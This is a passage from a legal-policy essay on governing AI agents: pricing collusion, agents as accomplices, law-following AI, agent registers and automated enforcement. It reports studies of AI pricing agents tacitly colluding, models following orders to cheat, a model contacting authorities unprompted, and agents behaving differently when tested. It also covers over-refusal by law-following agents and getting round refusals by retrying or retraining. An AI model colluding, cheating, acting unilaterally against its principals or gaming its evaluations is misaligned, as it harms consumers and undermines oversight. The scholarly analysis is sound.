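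AB 325 may have more effect on how lawsuits begin. In federal court, a plaintiff alleging a conspiracy generally has to state facts that rule out the possibility that the firms acted independently. California now requires only facts that make a conspiracy plausible, so more plaintiffs should get far enough to demand the defendants' prompts and logs. They must still prove an agreement at trial, and the logs may show there was none if two agents only reacted to public prices.

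European law has a similar gap. *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion* (Brambilla, 2025) examines how firms subject to the EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements could unwittingly let their software coordinate prices.

### Banning the pricing rule

Harrington proposes making certain pricing algorithms illegal, whether or not anybody agreed to use them. Courts had to focus on communication because they could not observe a manager's strategy, but they can, in principle, inspect a program's. The law could therefore ban a program for keeping prices high by rewarding rivals for high prices and punishing them for low ones.

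Reading the code seldom reveals the strategy of a modern AI system, so Harrington would also test how it behaves. An investigator could keep costs and demand the same, change only the rival's last price, and record how the program responds. Calvano and colleagues likewise suggest that authorities require firms to hand over their pricing algorithms and test them in a simulation of the industry. Language models suit this approach quite well because, unlike a sales manager's decisions, theirs can be rerun. An investigator with a copy of the agent and its notes could rerun a past decision with a competitor's price changed, as Fish and colleagues did in their simulation.

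The hard part is deciding which responses to ban, because a shop that matches a rival's price cut may be punishing the rival or may want to keep its own customers. Harrington suggests judging a proposed ban by how much more likely it is to catch a collusive pricing program than a competitive one. Suppose 50 of 1,000 programs are collusive, and a ban catches 80 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the others. The ban is eight times as likely to catch a collusive program, but it would hit 95 competitive programs and 40 collusive ones. Harrington accepts that nobody yet knows which properties to ban, and proposes finding out by simulating many markets with and without each restriction.

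A ban on punishment strategies could also miss some high prices set by language models. In theory, impatient sellers should collude less, because future retaliation matters less to them. Calvano's programs behaved this way, but when Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 to prefer earlier profits to later ones, its average price hardly changed. This suggests that some high prices may not depend on a calculated threat of punishment, though the evidence is weak because the instruction did not say how strongly to prefer earlier profits.

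Harrington argues that the Federal Trade Commission could apply such a ban under its existing power against "unfair methods of competition", which does not require an agreement. Of the three legal responses, only his could reach two agents that learned to keep prices high without any human agreeing to it. The current rules work against people who conspire and use agents to carry out their plan, but they fail when agents collude tacitly, because the agents' principals have broken no law.

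Agents that can send messages may restore some of the evidence, since their messages could be used much as a manager's emails are. Fish and colleagues cite an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models colluded using the means of communication available to them. A court would still have to decide whether two programs can agree to something that neither of their principals knew about. Harrington doubts that judges would accept that they can.

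### Accomplices who may talk

Cartels that do rely on an agreement are also vulnerable because, like most large frauds, they need helpers, and any helper may talk. From 1992 to 1995 Mark Whitacre, an executive at the American food company Archer Daniels Midland, worked secretly for the FBI, recording meetings at which his company and its rivals fixed the price of lysine, an animal feed additive. In 1996 the company pleaded guilty to fixing the prices of lysine and citric acid and agreed to pay $100 million.

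If each helper in a scheme has an independent 3 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 6 per cent with two helpers and 46 per cent with 20. These figures are only illustrative, because real helpers influence one another. In practice, tips uncovered 43 per cent of the workplace frauds studied in a 2024 report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, and about half of those tips came from employees.

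Competition authorities encourage confessions with leniency programmes, which waive penalties for the first cartel member to report. When the European Commission fined Europe's main truck makers in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel.

Such programmes work by making cartel members distrust one another. Suppose a firm expects another $30 million from a cartel and would pay a $100 million fine if caught. The authorities have a 20 per cent chance of discovering the cartel unaided, so if the firm trusts its partner, its expected fine is $20 million and it stays silent. If it thinks there is a chance *x* that the partner will confess first, its expected fine rises to 20 + 80*x* million dollars. When *x* is above 12.5 per cent, the expected fine exceeds the $30 million gain, so even a modest suspicion gives the firm a reason to confess.

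Leniency programmes do not work when agents collude tacitly, because the agents' principals have committed no offence to confess and may not know that their prices are too high.

### When agents are the helpers

Agents could also replace human helpers in plainly illegal acts such as bribery or false accounting. An agent has none of the motives that lead people to expose a fraud, such as fear of prison, hope of a reward or a quarrel with the boss. If a fraud that needed 20 people now needs two people and some software, the chance of exposure in the example falls from 46 per cent to 6 per cent.

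Agents might make up for some of this by refusing dishonest instructions. In experiments that Nils Köbis and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, people and language models were told to cheat for someone else, for example by misreporting income in a tax game. Most people refused to cheat as fully as instructed, while the models usually complied. Forbidding the models to cheat in that specific task reduced their cheating the most, but a dishonest principal will not give that instruction.

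A model may also refuse when collusion is impossible. Before their main experiment, Fish and colleagues tested several models as pricing agents for a seller with no competitors. In two of three runs, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 refused to continue, once because its advice could "potentially manipulate prices". ChatGPT, running GPT-4, told them it would not help a seller collude, although GPT-4 agents had kept prices high in their simulations. These are old models, but refusals that depend on how a request is worded give little protection against conduct that sounds innocent.

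An agent's refusal is also less of a problem for a wrongdoer than a person's. A bookkeeper who refuses to falsify an invoice remembers the request, so asking her is dangerous. If an agent refuses, its principal can delete the conversation and try again. If the agent refuses nine times in ten and each attempt is independent, 22 attempts give a 90 per cent chance that it complies at least once. The principal can also switch to a more compliant model. A developer that keeps its own record of refusals could notice 22 similar requests, but it has no such record when the principal runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

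Some AI agents have reported their principals. In tests that Anthropic described in May 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed the authorities or the press about apparent fraud when it had access to email and an instruction to act boldly. An agent that did this reliably could provide strong evidence of any crime it helped with. But agents often see only some of the facts, and a competitor could plant false documents for them to find. Dishonest principals would avoid an agent that reported them, and honest ones might too if it made mistakes. Mistaken reports would do less damage if they went to a company's own compliance officer, but even accurate ones would achieve little if the officer's boss had ordered the fraud.

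Logs can replace part of what an informer provides, but without a tip-off, investigators need some other reason to ask for them. An agent's written reasoning is also an unreliable guide to collusion. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine language models in markets with two or three sellers. The model whose stated reasoning best matched the structure of its pricing decisions still charged more than the competitive price. Lee and Park conclude that reading such reasoning is not a sufficient safeguard by itself.

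The need for accomplices therefore becomes a weaker safeguard but does not disappear. Somebody still has to set up the agents and receive the money, and an engineer or a bank clerk may notice something odd. In July 2025 the Justice Department began offering people who report antitrust crimes rewards of up to 30 per cent of the criminal fine. A reward could tempt the one engineer who knows what the agents are doing. The offer has no effect on a person who runs the scheme alone, and authorities would probably catch him only through a victim's complaint, a suspicious payment or a random inspection of his records.

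## Checks before the act and enforcement by machine

Penalties, audits and lawsuits mostly come after the harm. Several scholars would rather check an AI agent before it acts, by building it to refuse illegal orders, linking it to a registered owner, or testing each act against the law as the agent performs it. Regulators could also use their own agents, which might let ordinary enforcement keep up but would remove some of the slowness that protects people from the state.

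### Agents that refuse illegal orders

The developer of a loyal AI agent has to decide what it should do when a crime would benefit its principal. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues use the term "AI henchman" for a loyal agent that commits the crime if it expects to get away with it. They want agents that refuse to break the law, even when directly ordered to. The two kinds of agent are hard to tell apart by their behaviour, because a competent henchman also avoids offences that the authorities could easily trace to its principal. A clean record under supervision is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave unsupervised.

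Under their proposal, the law would place duties on the agent itself, without giving it rights, and would make people responsible for building agents that fulfil those duties. A legislature could require developers to take reasonable care that their agents follow the law, or make anyone who deploys a henchman strictly liable. For the riskiest uses, an agent would have to pass a test before deployment.

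O'Keefe and colleagues argue most strongly for checks before the act when agents work for government. A prison governor who wants to withhold medicine as a punishment needs a nurse who will go along with it, and she may refuse or tell a reporter. If AI agents run the pharmacy, he may only need to type an instruction. Prisoners would struggle to sue afterwards, because American law often protects officials and the state from claims for damages. An agent that refused the instruction, as the nurse might have, would prevent the punishment before anybody fell ill.

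Telling an agent to obey the law does not reliably work. In the toner experiment, the instruction helped some models far more than others. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the training methods used to control agents often fail, so even an honest developer might sell an agent that breaks the law. Dishonest principals are a harder problem because they would prefer an agent willing to break the law for them, and they can download an open-weight model and retrain it until it stops refusing. Law-following design is therefore more promising for agents that a government buys, or that people rent from an established company, than for agents that criminals run themselves.

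### Which laws, and who interprets them

O'Keefe and colleagues would not make agents obey every law. They consider the central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law much more important than the ban on jaywalking, but they leave open exactly which laws agents should follow. Even central rules can be hard to apply to software, because negligence law compares the defendant with a reasonable person and most serious crimes require a guilty mind. According to Kolt, courts could adapt these concepts to machines, or developers could design agents to avoid whatever would be illegal if a person did it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already define some AI risks by whether a model's conduct would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it.

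An agent also needs a way to act when the law is unclear. If courts disagree about whether a company may copy prices from a rival's website, for example, an agent that relies on its own reading of the cases may reach a conclusion that no judge would accept and act on it thousands of times. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict what a court would decide. The prediction would have to ignore the chance of bribing the judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon, since none of these makes an act lawful. Predicting court decisions would also help little with the many rules on government that never come before a court.

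Somebody must also decide how much legal doubt the agent may tolerate. Lawyers take such risks too, but for one client at a time, whereas the agent may apply the same threshold to thousands of decisions. Suppose it goes ahead with anything it considers at least 90 per cent likely to be lawful. If it makes 10,000 decisions at exactly that threshold, and its estimates are accurate, it will break the law about 1,000 times. A threshold of 99.9 per cent would prevent nearly all of these violations, but the agent would also refuse a lot of ordinary business.

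Uniform obedience would also magnify judges' mistakes, because one trial judge's ruling could change the conduct of every law-following agent in the country overnight. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that three randomly chosen judges should hear such disputes first, as three-judge panels already do in some American election cases.

### Proving that an agent obeys

A test before deployment covers only a sample of an agent's behaviour. Even if the agent broke no law in 3,000 randomly chosen cases, a regulator could not confidently rule out thousands of violations in the next ten million.

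Agents also often recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Kolt warns that highly capable agents might avoid obvious violations while committing others that people cannot easily detect. He suggests using advanced AI systems as examiners. These systems could run far more tests than people can, though they might miss the same violations if they ran on the same model as the agent. Evidence from real use would help, and the newsletter AI Frontiers has published a proposal for "model deployment cards" that would report how agents behave after release.

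It would be better if agents obeyed the law even when they didn't expect to be caught breaking it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described people who take an "internal point of view", treating the law as a standard for judging conduct, including their own. Kolt thinks an agent with this attitude might respect a rule's purpose as well as its wording, which would help keep it from exploiting loopholes. But it is an open question whether anyone can build such an agent, or distinguish it from one that has only learned to score well on tests.

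O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest a more modest measure for private developers, requiring them to disclose which laws they instruct their agents to follow and how the agents perform. Kolt points out that compliance with the law was not among the "hard constraints" in the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026. Disclosure would at least let a bank or hospital compare agents before renting one.

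### A registered owner for every agent

Companies that do business in an American state must register there and name someone to accept court papers for them. A customer can therefore sue a company without finding out who owns it. Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that AI agents need a similar system. Registering agents mattered little when users had to type in their own card details for every purchase, but once an agent works unattended for days, a supplier that has signed a contract with it may not know whom to sue.

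Hadfield proposes that governments create a public register of agents and require anyone who deals with an agent to check it, much as employers must already check that new staff may work in the country. Sellers would then do much of the enforcement, and a regulator could stop an agent from doing business by cancelling its registration. A private register could not do this, because it binds only its own members.

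The scheme depends on sellers expecting to lose more than they gain by accepting orders from unregistered agents. Suppose a shop earns $4 on each such order, and the fine for accepting one is $200. The shop profits if it expects the regulator to catch fewer than one in 50. Checking would also have to be automatic, since a shop that receives 10,000 orders a day cannot look up each agent by hand.

*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes voluntary registration for agents. Basic registration would give an agent a unique identifier. A higher tier would offer legal protections, including limited liability, as an incentive to register. The top tier would require a surety bond, which guarantees payment if the agent causes a loss, and a dispute-resolution contract that software as well as people can process. Werbach expects the information from registration to help insurers set prices, so registration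 could spread without a government order.

Limited liability may also attract careless owners, because it deliberately creates the judgment-proof problem, in which those responsible for harm can't be made to pay for all of it. Werbach would let courts set the protection aside as a last resort, but that requires a lawsuit after the accident.

Registration also does little about agents that don't need a willing seller, such as the one that broke into Hugging Face. A fraudster could pay a stranger to register as the owner, or register one agent and run a thousand copies under its number. The register would then lead to a name, but not necessarily to the person in charge or the copy that did the damage. Arbel and colleagues describe this difficulty.

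### Responsibility without legal personhood

Hadfield thinks agents may eventually need to own property and be sued in their own names, because tracing every contract back to a human is expensive. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) also uses the corporation as its model.

The scholar Shruti Rajagopalan considers legal personhood neither necessary nor sufficient. In an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, she argues that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to companies, Hindu idols and rivers, have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may have no officeholder. If such an agent were made a legal person, a victim could name it as a defendant, but nobody would answer the lawsuit, there would be no money to pay a judgment, and there would be no way to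 make the agent stop.

Rajagopalan finds that negligence, product liability and three other doctrines all fail when nobody can identify the agent's developer or deployer. Her remedy borrows from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones and lorries. It combines registration, identification, verification, proof that somebody can pay, a traceable history and a power to suspend.

The comparison with transport is weakest for the agents that worry her most. Police can impound an unregistered lorry, and a ship eventually has to enter a port. An agent running on a computer in somebody's flat is harder to intercept, so a regulator that cannot find its owner would have to go through the companies that supply the agent's bank account, internet connection or computing power. O'Keefe and colleagues raise the possibility of AI chips that run only certified agents. That could work in large new data centres,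 but not on chips that people already own.

Supporters of personhood reply that it would give the law something to punish. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* suggests that a judge could bar a lawbreaking AI from using computing power, which would matter to an agent that needs it to pursue its goals. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats personhood as a bundle of separable rights and responsibilities, so legislators could make an agent answerable for its contracts without deciding whether it is conscious. Idaho and Utah have ruled out personhood by statute, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*. Whichever side is right, a judge has to find an agent's money or computers before taking them away, and that requires most of what Rajagopalan proposes.

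### Limits that agents already meet

In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) are confident in ordinary software partly because of the API, a fixed set of requests that a company's server accepts from other programs. If an airline's API lets programs search for flights and buy tickets but not change a fare, an agent cannot change a fare through it, whatever its user wants. The server can also require a password or limit the size of a purchase. Unlike a fine, these restrictions work even if the agent does not care about the consequences.

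They use the law of agency as a list of problems for engineers to solve. One is disloyalty, which they find that computer science's theory of agents omits, so they propose training agents to avoid conflicts of interest. They also want agents to explain their actions in ways that help the user prevent or correct a mistake. That seems realistic when an agent books a two-week holiday, but less so when a company's agent places thousands of orders a day.

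An API mainly protects the company that designed it. For example, a hostile user could tell an agent to publish 100,000 false political posts that seem to come from many different people. A social network can limit how often each account posts, but the agent can spread the posts over more accounts, and the server cannot tell from the form of a request whether the post is true. Some agents also use websites through an ordinary browser, where they can do almost anything a person could. An agent that finds a security flaw can also make the server do things its owner did not intend.

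### One order through a legal check

A server can confirm that an agent has permission to use a system without establishing who is legally responsible for the agent or whether the act is lawful. *Law at the Speed of AI*, which Natasha Blycha and colleagues published in November 2026, proposes a legal check at the moment of each act.

Suppose a furniture maker's agent wants to order €30,000 of oak from a sawmill's agent. A register ties each agent to a company. The furniture maker has attached to its agent a machine-readable legal document that allows orders up to €50,000 and forbids buying illegally logged timber. Before the order goes out, software checks it against this document. The software only has to compare two numbers to check the spending limit. To check the timber, it has to apply the law in force at that moment, so a ban that begins at midnight applies to an order placed a minute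 later. If the document requires "adequate" proof of origin, the software has to interpret the word, perhaps with a language model.

The software records the result of its check, and the order goes ahead, stops or waits for a person. If the furniture maker withdraws the agent's authority an hour later, the next order fails the check. An investigator would have a record of who authorised what without having to reconstruct it.

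Nobody has yet shown that this design works in practice. *Law at the Speed of AI* lists empirical validation as one of its open questions and participants who stay outside the system as one of its limits. The software also depends on the information the agents supply. If the sawmill's agent supplies a forged certificate of origin, the order passes. A harmful pattern could also pass, because each of the investment adviser's 200,000 deductions looked like a small fee correction on its own.

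Strict checks would bring back the shortage of reviewers if the software referred many orders to a person. A court could also later disagree with a decision the software made in a fraction of a second, so the company would still need lawyers and insurance.

### Regulators with agents of their own

Some violations will get past all these checks, so somebody has to look for them. O'Keefe and colleagues think governments may need AI agents to do this, because people without their help will not be able to reliably judge what very capable systems are doing.

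Faster detection can restore a safeguard without any change in the law. Suppose a company's agents add $200,000 of unlawful fees a day, and the maximum fine is $1 million. If the regulator takes 30 days to stop the scheme, the company collects $6 million and can treat the fine as a minor expense. If the regulator's agents compare customers' bills every night and stop the scheme after three days, the company collects $600,000. The same fine then deters the company if it expects a more than 60 per cent chance of having to pay.

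Software shortens some steps much more than others. Suppose a regulator takes 30 days to notice a violation, five to identify the company and 14 to get a court order. If software cuts the 30 days to one, the process takes 20 days instead of 49. To go much faster, the regulator would need a quicker judge or the power to halt the conduct before a hearing.

Agencies may also be slow to adopt the tools. They buy software through long tenders and compete for engineers with companies that pay far more. Officials may also be cautious, because they will have to answer to legislators if a system falsely accuses a thousand people but may never hear about a thousand frauds they miss. Hadfield adds that private companies hold most of the knowledge about how advanced AI works, so a regulator could have fast agents and still not know what to look for. Still, the US Treasury credited machine learning with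 helping it recover about $1 billion of cheque fraud in the 2024 financial year.

Better tools do not correct an agency's priorities, and if those priorities lead to unfair enforcement, faster software produces the unfairness sooner. In 2023 Hadi Elzayn and colleagues estimated that the US Internal Revenue Service audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Their simulations suggested that choosing audits to find the most unpaid tax would not produce such a gap, but that focusing on wrongly claimed tax credits tended to.

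Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed giving private companies a reason to invent better supervision. The government would set a target, such as an accident rate for self-driving cars below that of human drivers. Licensed private regulators would compete to devise rules and tests that meet it, and each developer would choose its regulator. The danger is that developers would choose the most lenient one. The government would have to check the results and withdraw licences from regulators that miss the target, so it would still need its own expertise.

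### What slow enforcement protects

An agency that can keep up with AI agents can also catch people for offences it used to ignore. Suppose a driver slightly exceeds the speed limit 200 times a year, the fine is $100, and the police catch one offence in 1,000. She can expect to pay $20 a year. If cameras and software catch every offence, she owes $20,000 a year at the same fine. Legislators may set penalties high because they expect the police to miss most offenders. In Surden's terms, the cost of policing is a latent constraint on the state.

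Kolt warns against "perfect enforcement", in which authorities discover and punish even the smallest violation. Such enforcement could suppress civil disobedience, and people who want to challenge a bad law might face punishment before a court has heard them. It would also give great power to whoever controls the enforcing agents. A company that supplied them could steer them away from violations by its own business, and an authoritarian government could use them against its critics.

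Zittrain (2008), in *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement*, made a similar case about devices that their makers can alter remotely. In 2006 a Texas court found that EchoStar's television recorders infringed a patent and ordered the company to disable the recording function in millions of them, most already in customers' homes. No court would have sent officials to those homes to do this by hand. The order was on hold pending an appeal when Zittrain wrote.

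Machines can also apply a mistake everywhere at once. Zittrain describes an American-funded internet service for Iranians that blocked pornography by rejecting any address containing the letters "ass", including usembassy.state.gov. Incomplete enforcement can benefit the people a law protects. Film companies opposed the video recorder but later earned a lot from video rentals. Some copyright owners leave unauthorised clips online while they decide whether the publicity is worth having.

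The state has traditionally needed many helpers, such as police officers, landlords and banks, and any of them could refuse or tell the public. According to Zittrain, the FBI's use of a car's built-in microphone to eavesdrop on the people inside became known only because the manufacturer objected. AI agents would let the state do without many of these helpers, just as they let a fraudster do without accomplices.

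*Law at the Speed of AI* cites Australia's Robodebt scheme as an example of automated harm, though the scheme used software much simpler than AI. From 2015 the government compared welfare payments with tax records and often spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. A student who earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and correctly claimed benefits for the other half would appear to have earned A$500 a fortnight throughout. She could receive a demand for repayment and have to find old payslips to disprove it. In 2021 a federal judge approving a settlement found that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

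Law-following agents could cause a milder version of the same problem. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that some disobedience is probably necessary for the law to develop. If an agent refuses to copy a film clip for a teacher because it cannot tell whether a court would allow the copy, the agent restricts her more than the film's owner might.

### Caps and appeals

Legislators can use machines to find violations without automating every punishment. Zittrain objects less to surveillance that only starts a case. A driver can dispute a red-light camera's report in court, and the camera does not treat her differently because of her race or wealth. A legislature could also cap what one person owes in a year, or cut the fine as detection improves. In the speeding example, a 10-cent fine would keep the driver's yearly cost at $20.

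Tolerating small violations works better for people than for AI agents. If the police ignore drivers who are less than five miles an hour over the limit, most drivers gain a little freedom and do little harm. If a regulator ignores overcharges below $5, a company's agents can add $4.99 to every bill, much as they can stay below a reporting threshold.

A right of appeal helps only if the tribunal can keep up. If even 2 per cent of a million penalty notices were appealed, it would face 20,000 cases. Winning an appeal may also help only the person who brought it. Some Robodebt recipients won before a tribunal in 2017, but the government neither challenged those rulings nor stopped using the method on others. A stronger rule would require independent officials to review a random sample of notices and suspend the whole system if too many were wrong.

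The case for slow enforcement is much stronger for people than for software that a company runs, because a billing agent does not need mercy or civil disobedience. A regulator could therefore be allowed to halt such an agent immediately, as exchanges halt trading, while penalties against its owner still went through the courts. The distinction is harder to draw when people use an agent to exercise their own rights. If a tenants' group organises a rent strike through an agent, halting the agent also halts the protest, so the group should be able to get a hearing within days.
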